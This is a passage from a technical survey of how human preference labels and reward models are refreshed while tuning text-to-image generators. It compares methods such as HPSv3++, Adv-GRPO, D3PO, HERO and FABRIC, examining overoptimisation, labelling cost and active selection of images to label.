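The Seedream team collected preference labels on images from several versions of its own model and from other models, so the labels link new images to old ones. It trained three scorers, for prompt matching, aesthetics and text rendering, and tuned the generator by backpropagating through them, much as ReFL does. It then labelled the tuned generator's images, trained a "bad-case-aware" scorer on those labels, tuned against that scorer, and repeated the process. According to *Seedream 2.0*, these repeated rounds improve the best result tuning can reach, and are more stable and easier to control than updating the scorers continuously.

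The stability claim is plausible because a scorer that stays fixed for a whole round gives the generator a steady target, and the developers can test it before they use it. But the account of the loop omits the number of rounds, the number of labels per round and any measurement of what retraining added. The report shows all the scorers' ratings rising steadily during tuning, but scores can also rise during overoptimisation.

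Other developers have the annotators and the data that relabelling requires. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds image pairs, trains people to judge aesthetics, monitors the quality of their labels and collects data quickly. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an adapted form of GRPO and separate scorers for different aspects of an image, each with its own human preference labels. Both report better images after tuning, but those improvements reflect the whole tuning stage, so they don't show whether retraining the scorer helps.

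A large and recent set of labels doesn't remove the need to check the tuned generator. Arena runs a website where users compare images from unnamed generators and vote for the better one. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. When they tuned FLUX.2-dev against this scorer alone, the score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. The same happened when they tuned it against PickScore, whose labels are much older.

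Votes on images from so many recent generators should narrow the gap between the rated images and the untuned generator's outputs, but they do less to narrow the gap that tuning creates. Some of the decline may also come from the scorer's errors on images similar to those people rated, since Ban and colleagues think votes only weakly reflect faults such as a missing object.

Their remedy was to add other scores for following the prompt and to write detectors for faults that they had noticed in tuned images. A vision-language model answers a question about each fault, and a positive answer cancels any credit from the preference scorer. If $z$ is the image's normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault, the new score is

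$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0).$$

If an image contains garbled text that the prompt didn't request, a score of $z = 1.5$ drops to 0, but a score of $z = -0.5$ stays the same. Images without the fault get no bonus, so passing the detector doesn't by itself add to the score.

Some detectors also show the vision-language model the untuned generator's image for the same prompt. Tuning made some cartoons too photorealistic, which Ban and colleagues found hard to judge from a single picture. Human annotators may well have the same difficulty, which is another reason to include old images in a relabelling round.

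In blind votes on Arena, the tuned FLUX.2-dev scored 69 points higher than the untuned one. On the usual Elo scale, that corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The detectors cover only faults that somebody has already found, as does ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' add-on for malformed objects. The votes on the tuned model are human labels on its outputs, so Arena could use them to train its next scorer.

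### HPSv3++ and labels on a newer generator

*HPSv3++* is the most detailed public account of updating an image scorer. Its team started from HPSv3 and collected human labels on images from Qwen-Image, a newer generator missing from HPSv3's data. All the labelled images come from the untuned Qwen-Image, so the labels address the gap between an old dataset and a new generator but include no human judgments on the further gap that tuning creates.

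Qwen-Image made six pictures for each of 185,401 prompts. Annotators picked the pictures that followed the prompt best and worst, then the best and worst for aesthetics, and each best and worst picture formed a preference pair. The aesthetic rules put structural faults first, so a picture with an obviously broken body could not be picked as the best. After cleaning, the dataset, HPDv3++, had about 212,000 pairs, with about 95,000 for following the prompt and 117,000 for aesthetics.

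Best-and-worst pairs are easier to rank than most pairs in a GRPO group. If quality is normally distributed, the best and worst of six pictures are on average about 2.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two pictures chosen at random. A scorer that is accurate on best-and-worst pairs may therefore still rank typical pairs from the same group poorly.

During cleaning, the team discarded a pair when both the old HPSv3 and a general vision-language model disagreed with the annotator. This removes careless labels, but it also removes pairs that the annotator judged correctly and both models got wrong, which are the pairs a relabelling round most needs. Cleaning reduced about 309,000 pairs to 212,000, although an unknown part of that drop came from removing duplicates and bad prompts. The test pairs went through the same filter, so HPSv3's measured accuracy on them is probably too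 high.

**Learning without forgetting.** The first training stage uses gradient projection to protect what the scorer learned from HPDv3. At each step, the team computes the gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ of the loss on new pairs and the gradient $g_{\text{old}}$ on a batch of old pairs. If their inner product is positive, a step that helps with the new pairs also helps with the old ones, and the team uses $g_{\text{new}}$ as it is. Otherwise, it removes the part that conflicts:

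$$g = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{old}}$$

With $g_{\text{new}} = (3, -1)$ and $g_{\text{old}} = (0, 2)$, the inner product is −2 and the result is $(3, 0)$. A small step along this direction still reduces the loss on the new pairs but leaves the loss on the old batch unchanged, to a first approximation.

This protection is only approximate. Each old batch is a small sample drawn from 285,000 pairs, and the optimiser, AdamW, rescales the gradient before taking a step, so the actual step may still conflict with the old pairs. The method also needs the old data, and developers who have it could simply mix old and new pairs in every batch. The published ablation doesn't compare the two approaches.

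In the second stage, the scorer also receives an estimate of the generator's capability, which a small network infers from the images, and the tuning step, which the developer supplies as a number from 0 to 1. These inputs rescale and shift the features in the last part of the scorer, so the same image can get different scores early and late in tuning.

The team trained this stage on the aesthetic pairs and about 54,000 groups of unlabelled images. Two-thirds came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Qwen-Image, three generators of increasing strength. The rest came from successive tuning checkpoints of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev. One part of the loss trains the scorer to rank images from different generators, and another rewards it for spreading out its scores within a group.

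The next table separates the effects of the stages. The last two columns give accuracy on test pairs from HPDv3++.

| Scorer | HPDv3 | Aesthetics | Following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 on a newer network | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After the first stage | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After both stages | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

After the first stage, which used the new human labels with gradient projection, accuracy on HPDv3 was slightly below that of the original HPSv3. On the new aesthetic pairs, this stage only recovered the accuracy lost by changing the network. It helped most with prompt following.

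The rise to 86.7% came from the second stage. The ranking part of the loss may have trained HPSv3++ to favour images from stronger generators. That would help on HPDv3, where most pairs contain images from two different generators, but not in GRPO, which compares images from the same generator.

That can't be the full explanation, because accuracy on pairs from Qwen-Image alone also rose in the second stage. Two more passes through the aesthetic labels could explain the aesthetic gain. The eight-point gain in prompt following is harder to explain, since this stage used no prompt-following labels. How the capability network is trained also matters a lot. When the team trained it in advance to recognise generators and then froze it, HPDv3 accuracy reached only 77.8%.

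HPSv3++ shows small signs of forgetting on other datasets. Scores fell from 66.8% with HPSv3 to 66.0% with HPSv3++ on ImageReward's test pairs, and from 72.2% to 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic's. This may be because gradient projection used old pairs only from the HPDv3 training set, but the change of network may also have contributed.

**HPSv3++ as a tuning target.** The team tuned Qwen-Image twice with the same settings, once against each scorer, and had 12 people compare the results on 100 prompts. The raters preferred the HPSv3++ version in 77.5% of comparisons. Even if each prompt counts as a single observation, the margin of error is about eight points, so this is good evidence that HPSv3++ was the better target in that setting. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the new labels, because the two scorers also differ in their networks and in the whole second stage.

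The benefit also depends on how aggressively the generator is tuned. The HPSv3++ paper used more aggressive settings for Qwen-Image than for the other generators, and it reports that such settings make both scorers easier to exploit. Under gentler settings, the visible differences between the two scorers' results were smaller. The benefit also varies in the GenEval scores below, which were measured after 500 steps of tuning on each scorer.

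| Generator and scorer | Untuned | Best checkpoint | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, HPSv3 | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Qwen-Image, HPSv3++ | 0.947 | 0.976 | 0.968 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.825 |
| FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3++ | 0.870 | 0.908 | 0.903 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, HPSv3 | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.803 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, HPSv3++ | 0.869 | 0.873 | 0.831 |

On FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3++ prevented most of the late decline. On Stable Diffusion XL, it only slowed the decline, and the generator ended below its starting point, despite the abstract's claim of consistent improvement. The team warns that generators can still exploit the scorer, for example through subtle structural errors and highly repetitive patterns.

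### Score spread as a sign of familiarity

HPSv3++ relies on the idea that a scorer's scores are more spread out for familiar kinds of image. Results from the first stage give this some support. When the scorer was trained on Qwen-Image pairs, the standard deviation of its scores within groups of Qwen-Image pictures doubled, from 2.79 to 5.63. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose images were already familiar, it rose only from 3.53 to 3.65.

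A wide spread of scores may show that a scorer has trained on similar images, but it doesn't show that the scorer ranks them correctly. The Bradley-Terry loss rewards larger score gaps between the images in each training pair, so training on a kind of image tends to widen its scores. The paper labels the first scorer in this comparison the original HPSv3. If that label is correct, the scorer's spread on Qwen-Image doubled while its accuracy on the aesthetic pairs went from 74.5% to 74.7%.

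The team also trained scorers to widen or narrow the spread of their scores. Over 3,000 steps, accuracy on HPDv3 stayed at about 77.5% with widening but fell from 77.3% to 75.5% with narrowing.

The spread of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during tuning. The team takes this as a sign that HPSv3 was losing its ability to tell good images from bad, but the spread could also have fallen because the images were becoming more alike. The spread of HPSv3++'s scores rose instead, from 1.23 to 2.67. HPSv3++ may have detected finer differences than HPSv3 could, or it may have magnified differences that no viewer would care about.

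The rise can't settle the question, because the team trained HPSv3++ to produce it. The loss sets a target for the ratio of the scorer's spread to its spread after the first stage. This target is $1 + 0.4t$, where $t$ is the tuning step on a scale from 0 to 1, so it reaches 1.4 at the end of tuning. When the team fed the scorer the same images and changed only $t$, the ratio for Stable Diffusion XL and Qwen-Image rose from about 1.0 to about 1.4, matching the target.

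How such a loss acts on unlabelled images is easy to work out. For a group of $K$ images with scores $r_i$, mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial r_i} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{K \sigma}.$$

Increasing the spread raises scores above the mean and lowers those below it. If the scorer ranks a group correctly, this makes the ranking clearer. If the scorer wrongly ranks a garish picture first, the same loss raises that picture's score further. The images from later tuning steps had no human labels to correct such a mistake.

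A wider spread may also have less effect on tuning than one would expect. Because of GRPO's normalisation, multiplying every score in a group by 1.4 leaves the advantages unchanged. The extra inputs can help only if they change the order of the images or the relative gaps between them. (The runs on Stable Diffusion XL also normalised by a global standard deviation, which lets a group with a wider spread have more influence.)

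A direct test would be to have people judge pairs of siblings from late in tuning, then compare how accurately the first-stage and second-stage scorers predict those judgements. If the second scorer were more accurate, the wider spread of its scores would at least partly reflect real differences in quality.

### Refreshing a scorer without new judgments

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so some teams update the scorer during tuning with images they assume to be good. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with Adv-GRPO. The team tuned Stable Diffusion 3 using PickScore as the scorer, and had Qwen-Image make eight reference pictures for each prompt. Whenever the generator's average score rose above the references' average, they took this as a sign of overoptimisation and retrained the last layers of PickScore's image network to score the references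 higher and the generator's pictures lower.

Twelve experts compared the results on 100 prompts. Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO had PickScores of 22.78 and 22.82, but the experts preferred Adv-GRPO's pictures for image quality in 70% of comparisons. (The paper's introduction gives the same figure for aesthetics.) Two generators with nearly the same PickScore can therefore differ clearly in image quality. Mao and colleagues observed that tuning on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality somewhat compared with the untuned model.

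Adv-GRPO's scorer is linked to human preference by the original Pick-a-Pic labels and by the assumption that Qwen-Image's pictures are better than the generator's. Retraining pushes the scorer towards being a classifier that distinguishes Qwen-Image's reference pictures from the generator's, like the one described earlier for estimating the shift. If the generator came to match the references exactly, an ideal classifier would score every picture 0.5 and provide no further guidance. Retraining therefore moves the generator towards Qwen-Image, including any features people dislike, and can't make it better than Qwen-Image. Because the updates are limited and occasional, the scorer keeps much of its original behaviour.

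A second version replaces PickScore with a small classifier, added to the general vision network DINOv2 and trained to tell reference images from generated ones. Human preference influences the training only through the choice of references. The experts preferred this version's images to those of the PickScore-tuned Flow-GRPO for quality in 93.5% of comparisons, although its PickScore was only 21.90.

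Continuously retraining the scorer can also fail, as Su and colleagues found with video. Their scorer rates partly denoised videos in the generator's compressed internal format. When the scorer was frozen, its average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while an automatic measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28. Retraining the scorer on the generator's latest videos didn't by itself prevent the loss of movement. The measure rose to about 90, then fell to 19 by step 750, when the videos were almost still.

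Their method, CoRe, takes up to ten training steps on the scorer for every step on the generator. Write $x^+$ and $x^-$ for the preferred and rejected videos in an existing pair, and $\hat x$ for a new video from the generator. The scorer's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(\hat x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big).$$

The first term alone would train the scorer to recognise generated videos, whatever their quality. The second keeps the scorer consistent with the old preference labels from the VideoDPO dataset. CoRe also stops rewarding the generator once a new video scores as high as the matching preferred one, and it pulls the generator's features towards those of the preferred videos.

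With these anchors, the movement score was 87 after 600 steps, and the total on VBench, an automatic benchmark, rose from 83.96 to 84.92. But the image quality score fell from 67.9 to 64.4 in the main results, and to about 61 in the appendix's runs with the same objective. These scores are automatic, so they don't show whether people would prefer the new videos. CoRe also relies on the VideoDPO labels to reflect human preference, and those labels don't cover the generator's new videos. The loss treats every new video as worse than the preferred one, even when the new video is better.

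Photographs are another substitute for new labels. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, argue that in many existing pairs even the preferred image has visible faults, so the label doesn't show the generator what a good picture looks like. They first trained the generator to make professional photographs from HPDv3 more probable relative to its own images. They then had an older inpainting model redraw the most eye-catching part of each photograph, usually making it worse, and used the original and the altered copy as a pair for Diffusion-DPO. With only 512 pairs, their results on automatic metrics were competitive with those of methods that use human comparisons.

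The anchor here is the taste of the photographers and of the people who selected their work. Nobody compared the photographs with the generator's pictures, and the photographs are little help in ranking two cartoons. Chen and colleagues also kept only photographs with above-average colourfulness, which could reinforce many scorers' existing bias towards strong colour. The altered copies contain the inpainting model's faults, which may differ from those the tuned generator develops.

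Cheng Xian and colleagues compare captions instead of images. They keep one image and have a language model alter its caption, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". The generator then learns to make the image more probable under the correct caption than under the altered one. These caption pairs don't go out of date the way image comparisons do when a new generator arrives, because the correct caption stays correct. But the pairs are based on what the picture shows, so training on them can teach a generator to follow its prompt without teaching it which of two faithful pictures people would prefer.

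## Collecting human feedback during tuning

A few researchers have people judge the current generator's images before each set of updates, instead of periodically retraining a frozen scorer. The labels then cover almost the same kinds of images that the generator is about to make.

The literature's terms for collecting feedback during tuning are unreliable. The survey by Wu and colleagues lists D3PO, an early method of this kind, as "offline", although people judged new images throughout its main experiments. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses no live feedback. It trains on stored examples of good images and treats the generator's new images as worse, without anyone looking at them.

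### D3PO and choices without a scorer

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, took the loss behind Diffusion-DPO and applied it to pairs that the generator makes during tuning. One epoch of D3PO goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, the current generator makes two images from the same starting noise. The sampler adds fresh randomness at every step, so the images differ.
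2. A person picks the better image or declares a tie.
3. Training makes each denoising step that led to the chosen image more likely, and each step that led to the other image less likely. A tie changes nothing.

Training on whole denoising paths would have taken more than 100 GB of graphics memory, so the team applied the loss to one denoising step at a time, using the probability of that step instead of the whole image's. This assumes that every step towards the preferred image was better than the matching step towards the other one. That can't always be true, since people may prefer an image for its composition even though its last steps produced a worse-looking hand. Over many pairs, these errors should partly cancel out.

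After each epoch, D3PO uses the tuned generator as the reference model for the next. As with GARDO's moving reference, this sets no limit on how far the generator can move from its starting point. Collecting labels during tuning makes that less dangerous. Probability can still shift to images nobody has compared, as in Diffusion-DPO, but if those images have become common, people will see them in the next epoch.

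The table shows three of the tasks, all of which used real human judgments.

| Task | Prompts | Judgments | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hands | "1 hand" | 1,000 images in each of 5 epochs | Not stated |
| Safe images | 14 suggestive phrases | 1,000 images in each of 10 epochs | One to label, one to check |
| Matching the prompt | 10,000 from the ImageReward data | 4,000 pairs in each of 10 epochs | 16 |

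For hands and safety, people looked at seven images per prompt and tagged the bad ones instead of comparing pairs. Every untagged image counted as better than every tagged one, so seven images could yield up to 12 ordered pairs. This reduces the labelling work but doesn't rank the acceptable images against each other. The shares of normal hands and safe images both rose during tuning. In another task, with an anime character generator, the share of deformed figures fell quickly and then levelled off.

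The prompt-matching task is closest to general preference tuning. Five new raters per image compared four versions of the generator on 300 prompts. They chose D3PO 55.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the untuned generator, 11% for supervised tuning on preferred images and 18.7% for a method that weights training images by a reward model. Random choice would give each version 25%.

Yang and colleagues also tested how much is lost by training on choices instead of scores. In these runs, a computed score, such as file size or an aesthetics predictor's rating, decided which image won. D3PO trained only on which image won, yet nearly matched DDPO and DPOK, which trained on the scores themselves. But the runs used 32,000 images (400 epochs of 80), far more than the team asked people to judge in its experiment on hands.

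### HERO and a few hundred judgments

Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed *HERO* to get more from each judgment. It tunes a generator on one prompt at a time. In each round, a person marks every image in a batch of 64 or 128 as good or bad, then picks the best of the good ones.

A small network then learns to map each image to a vector so that the good images lie closer to the best one than the bad images do. Write $s(x)$ for the cosine similarity between the vector of image $x$ and that of the best image. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way. For each good and bad image, the loss is

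$$\max\big\{0,\; s(x_{\text{bad}}) - s(x_{\text{good}}) + 0.5\big\}$$

If a good image has a similarity of 0.9 and a bad one 0.3, the loss is zero. If the good one has only 0.6, the loss is 0.2, and training pulls it closer to the best image or pushes the bad one away. (The paper prints the two similarities in the opposite order, which would be right for distances but would favour bad images here.)

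The team then uses the similarity $s(x)$ as the reward and updates the generator with DDPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier. In each round, the small network trains on the new labels and then scores only the images that a person has just judged, so it never has to extrapolate to an unlabelled image. However, it still has to estimate how good each good image is, based on the image's resemblance to the favourite.

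HERO also changes where sampling starts. From the second round on, it draws starting noise from small clouds around the noises that produced good images:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{N}\big(x_T^{\text{best}},\, 0.1\,I\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}\big(x_T^{(i)},\, 0.1\,I\big)$$

Half of the new images start from noise close to the best image's, and half from noise close to that of the $n$ good images. Each new noise has a correlation of about 0.95 with the one it came from, so its image tends to share the same broad layout. The finished system generates from these stored noises, so its success rates depend on the choice of noise as well as the tuned weights.

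On the "1 hand" prompt, untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a normal hand 11.9% of the time. HERO reached 34.2% after 1,152 labels, and D3PO reached 33.3% after about 5,000. This comparison is the basis for the claim that HERO needs a quarter of the feedback, but the D3PO figure comes from D3PO's own paper, which used different judges.

For four other prompts, each of three evaluators gave 512 labels to train their own version. The next table gives the average success rates.

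| | Blue rose in a vase | Black cat in a box | Narcissus and reflection | Mountains from a train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 35% | 42% | 41% | 41% |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | 48% | 37% | 28% | 94% |
| DreamBooth, trained on four chosen images | 48% | 45% | 85% | 92% |
| DDPO with PickScore | 71% | 56% | 62% | 38% |
| HERO | 81% | 75% | 91% | 99.5% |

HERO did best on all four tasks, but a better prompt nearly solved the train task without tuning. The same evaluators who labelled the images also graded the results, so the table shows how well HERO satisfied the person who trained it.

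The PickScore row compares live judgments with a frozen scorer. On the train-window prompt, tuning on PickScore achieved nothing, which Hiranaka and colleagues suggest is because people generally prefer a landscape without a window in front of it. This doesn't show that fresh labels caused HERO's lead, because the two methods also differ in what they reward. HERO's evaluators worked from success conditions written for each prompt, whereas PickScore was trained on general preferences.

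An ablation on the narcissus prompt shows that the efficiency comes from the choice of reward. Rewarding every good image equally gave 78% success, rewarding similarity to the average good image gave 82%, and rewarding similarity to the single best image gave 91%.

### What the labels cost

Hiranaka and colleagues timed their evaluators. A good-or-bad judgment took about half a second, and picking the best of 128 images took about 10 seconds. One round of labelling for the hand task therefore took about $128 \times 0.5 + 10 = 74$ seconds, and updating the generator took another 150 seconds.

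| | One round | Nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 74 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Updating the generator | 150 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Total | 224 seconds | 34 minutes |

Generating the images adds to the waiting time. The evaluator spends at least two-thirds of the session waiting, so one person could rate images for two or three runs at once. The updates are this short only because HERO trains on just the last few denoising steps. Training on all 20 would take about 595 seconds a round, or 89 minutes in total.

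Picking the best image takes as long as 20 ordinary judgments. If each pick counts as 20 labels, HERO used 1,332 labels instead of 1,152, and D3PO used 3.8 times as many labels as HERO instead of 4.3 times.

D3PO's prompt-matching task was much bigger, with 40,000 comparisons. Reading a prompt and comparing two images takes more than half a second. If it takes five seconds, which is a guess, the labelling would take about 56 hours, or three and a half hours for each of the 16 evaluators. That is a modest amount of work for a company, and much less than the two months of annotation behind ImageReward. But the labels only cover one run, and a second run with different settings would produce different images and need new labels.

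### Steering the sampler and leaving the weights alone

Feedback can also change a generator's outputs without any training. *FABRIC* (von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues, 2023) uses the images a person liked and disliked as extra inputs during sampling.

Image generators of this kind contain self-attention layers, in which each part of the picture draws on information from other parts. FABRIC adds noise to a liked image until it is as noisy as the picture in progress, runs it through the network and stores what the attention layers compute. The new picture can then draw on those stored features as if they were its own. FABRIC uses disliked images in the pass of classifier-free guidance that the sampler steers away from. The user then marks more images from the results, and the next batch draws on all the images marked so far.

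Because the weights stay fixed, one user's feedback can't damage the generator for anyone else, and deleting the marked images undoes the feedback's effect. For the same reason, the feedback doesn't permanently improve the generator. Each marked image needs an extra pass through the network at every step, so sampling gets slower as feedback builds up.

The published tests used no human feedback. In one, an early scorer called HPS selected the best and worst of four images in each of three rounds, over 1,000 prompts, and PickScore measured the outcome. In the other, a target picture stood in for the user's preferences, and the images most and least like it, as measured by CLIP, counted as liked and disliked. The measures improved over the rounds in both tests. These experiments show that the steering works when the feedback is consistent, but real people's feedback is often inconsistent.

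von Rütte and colleagues found that the diversity of FABRIC's images collapsed as soon as they added any feedback. Randomly dropping 30% of the words in the prompt restored some diversity but made the images worse overall. They also found that FABRIC can narrow the generator's output to its better images but struggles to produce anything beyond what the generator already makes. HERO has a similar limit because it needs at least a few good images to reinforce in the early batches.

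### Users in place of annotators

A deployed generator can collect feedback from far more people than a laboratory can. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a 14-day experiment in the Qwen App, where a system suggested further edits to users' images. Each version of the system received 5% of the traffic, or millions of users. They chose between suggested edits, however, and the experiment compared systems that write suggestions, not image generators.

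*Pinterest Canvas* (2026) reports tests in which users saw either product photos on plain white or the same products with generated backgrounds. The generated backgrounds raised the click-through rate by 18.0%, but the rate of clicks that lasted at least 30 seconds rose by only 7.6%. If both rates count the same impressions, the share of clicks that lasted that long fell by about 9%. A generator tuned on clicks would therefore learn something slightly different from one tuned on sustained interest.

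Both experiments used user behaviour to compare systems. Tuning a generator with it would take little of this traffic. If 1% of a million users each chose once between two images, the developer would have 10,000 fresh comparisons, twice the number of labels in D3PO's hand task.

Smaller studies work with individual users. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked for an image that suited a magazine's requirements. They gave feedback and saw new images based on it until one satisfied them. The interface showed scores for realism and colour vividness under each image, so the workers may have been responding to the scores as well as the images. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses a limited number of a user's choices to learn how much weight that user gives to each of several scores.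 Its test on real people used stored choices between existing images, from 631 Pick-a-Pic users with 50 test pairs each.

In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of how people's wishes enter the tuning of image generators, Yan and Cheng (2026) stress that choices and clicks are only stand-ins for what a user wants. People also often work out what they want by looking at results and revising, so a label from the start of a session may be out of date by the end, even if the generator hasn't changed.

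### Delay, noise and ties

Labels collected during tuning match the generator's current output only if they arrive before it changes much. Suppose 1% of the generator's images are garish, and each round of updates triples the odds of a garish image. After four rounds, 45% of its images are garish, but if labels arrive four rounds late, only about 1% of the labelled images will be.

Pausing the generator until the labels come in avoids this shift but leaves hardware idle. HERO's pauses last about a minute, whereas waiting for a 14-day user test would allow only two updates a month. Adding annotators shortens the wait. In D3PO's prompt-matching task, each of the 16 evaluators had 250 comparisons per epoch, which would take about 20 minutes at five seconds each.

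More annotators also bring more disagreement. If labels are right 70% of the time instead of 90%, it takes about nine times as many to average out the errors equally well. HERO is especially vulnerable to labelling errors because it measures every reward in a batch against a single favourite, so one careless pick affects all 128 images.

With a single evaluator, consistent taste is a bigger concern than random error. Two of HERO's evaluators trained separate generators on the train prompt, one preferring green mountains and the other snowy ones. Each generator's images still reflected its evaluator's taste when the prompt changed to one about a hiker on a hill. This is the aim for a personal generator, but in a product for everyone it would be a bias that more labels from the same person could not remove.

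*SPIE* (2025), a paper on image editing, argues that evaluators get worse at spotting unwanted changes to an image's structure as they tire. It uses a loop modelled on D3PO but replaces the people with AI feedback, which brings back the risk of exploiting a model's errors. Fatigue is especially harmful in live tuning because evaluators grow more tired as the crude faults disappear and the remaining ones become harder to see. HERO's 11 minutes of labelling may be short enough to avoid this problem. The D3PO evaluators, who made an average of 2,500 comparisons each, were probably affected by it.

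Labels also become less informative once most images are good. If a share $p$ of the images are good, a random pair contains one good and one bad image with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 21% for hands from the untuned generator and 45% at HERO's final success rate. If 95% of hands were normal, it would be under 10%, and D3PO would learn nothing from the other 90% or more of pairs because they would be ties.

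With HERO, people must still pick a favourite when every image is good. The network then has no bad images to learn from, but images that resemble the favourite still get a higher reward. As in GRPO, a difference that hardly matters to anyone can keep steering the generator, in this case because a person had to choose. The team did measure a slight loss of diversity compared with the untuned generator.

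### From one prompt to many

HERO's results come from five prompts and a few related ones. The best evidence that its tuning transfers to new prompts is on safety. After training on a single suggestive prompt, the generator's rate of safe images on D3PO's 14 prompts rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. But these images also started from the stored noises, so some of the improvement may not come from the tuned weights. Generating from ordinary random noise would isolate the effect of the weights. All the new prompts were closely related to the training prompt, and the tests don't show whether a generator tuned to draw hands still draws bicycles as well as before.

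Labelling 512 images takes about five minutes, so labelling that many for each of 10,000 prompts would take over 800 hours. D3PO's prompt-matching task suggests that separate labelling for each prompt isn't necessary. The task used 40,000 comparisons across 10,000 prompts, about four for each, and people still clearly preferred the result. Training on one prompt must have helped with others, at least for matching the text.

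That experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose mistakes are often obvious. An evaluator can reject a hand with seven fingers at a glance, but might need much longer to choose between two polished images from a newer generator, and evaluators would agree with each other less often. The cost estimates above are therefore probably too low for current models.

It is also unclear how much of D3PO's success depends on collecting labels during tuning. A team could test this by buying three sets of 40,000 comparisons for the same generator. They would collect the first set while tuning with D3PO. The second set would compare only images from the untuned generator, and the team would use it with the same loss. The third would also compare only the untuned generator's images, but would train a scorer for use with GRPO. If new raters preferred the generator tuned on the first set, its advantage over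 the one tuned on the second would measure the value of fresh images.

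## Choosing which images people should judge

A generator can make thousands of images for every one that a person has time to judge. HERO avoids this problem by tuning on a single prompt, so one evaluator can look at every image. A team that tunes on thousands of prompts has to leave most images unlabelled. It could choose which images to label at random or use active selection, which means choosing the images whose labels it expects to help most.

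### What makes a label worth buying

The simplest criterion is the scorer's uncertainty. The team sends annotators the pairs for which the scorer gives each image a roughly 50% chance of being preferred. The scorer may do this because people really are split (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has learned too little about such images (epistemic uncertainty). More labels reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

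Disagreement between several copies of a scorer helps to tell them apart. Suppose four copies all predict 50% for a pair. They agree that people are split, so a label would teach them little. If they predict 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the copies can't all be right. A common measure is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the copies' predictions:

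$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 bits for the first pair and 0.32 bits for the second. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) similarly uses an ensemble to estimate epistemic uncertainty and choose which steps of a language model's reasoning to label. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) also chooses questions by their expected information, but it uses the answers to work out what one user wants, not to train a scorer.

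Ma and colleagues built uncertainty into HPSv3 for a different purpose, to account for inconsistent labels. A pair of images with high uncertainty may therefore be one that people will never agree on.

The expected preference margin, meaning the predicted gap between two images' scores, also affects how much a label is worth. Suppose two images differ only in colour strength, by $d$ units, and each unit adds $\theta$ to the score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information, which measures how much one person's choice reveals about $\theta$, is

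$$I(d) = d^2\,\sigma(\theta d)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\theta d)\big)$$

With $\theta = 1$, this is 0.20 at $d = 1$, 0.44 at $d = 2.4$ and 0.17 at $d = 5$. A comparison is less informative when the images are nearly the same, because the choice is close to random, or very different, because almost everyone would choose the same one. The most informative pair is one on which about 92% of people would agree. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) also recommend favouring moderate score differences while still exploring many kinds of output. They tested Fisher-information methods on language models and found that comparing answers to different prompts also made labelling more efficient. This may not carry over to images, because people might struggle to compare a castle with a dog.

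When pairs are scored separately by uncertainty or margin, many of the top-ranked pairs may be near-copies of each other. A coverage criterion spreads the labels across more varied pairs. For this reason, BAL-PM, one of the methods surveyed in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), combines epistemic uncertainty with prompt diversity.

The labels should also cover the kinds of images that the generator produces more often as it is tuned. A scorer's predictions may be very uncertain for charcoal sketches, but this hardly matters if the generator is moving towards glossy photographs. *ActiveDPO* (2025), a method for language models, addresses this by choosing pairs with gradients of the tuned model's implicit score and alternating selection with tuning.

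### Two kinds of picture

The linear case shows how strongly uncertainty depends on which images already have labels. Let $\phi(x)$ be a list of features of image $x$, and let the score be a weighted sum of them. Up to a constant factor, the uncertainty estimate is

$$u(x) = \sqrt{\phi(x)^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)}, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_j \phi(x_j)\,\phi(x_j)^\top$$

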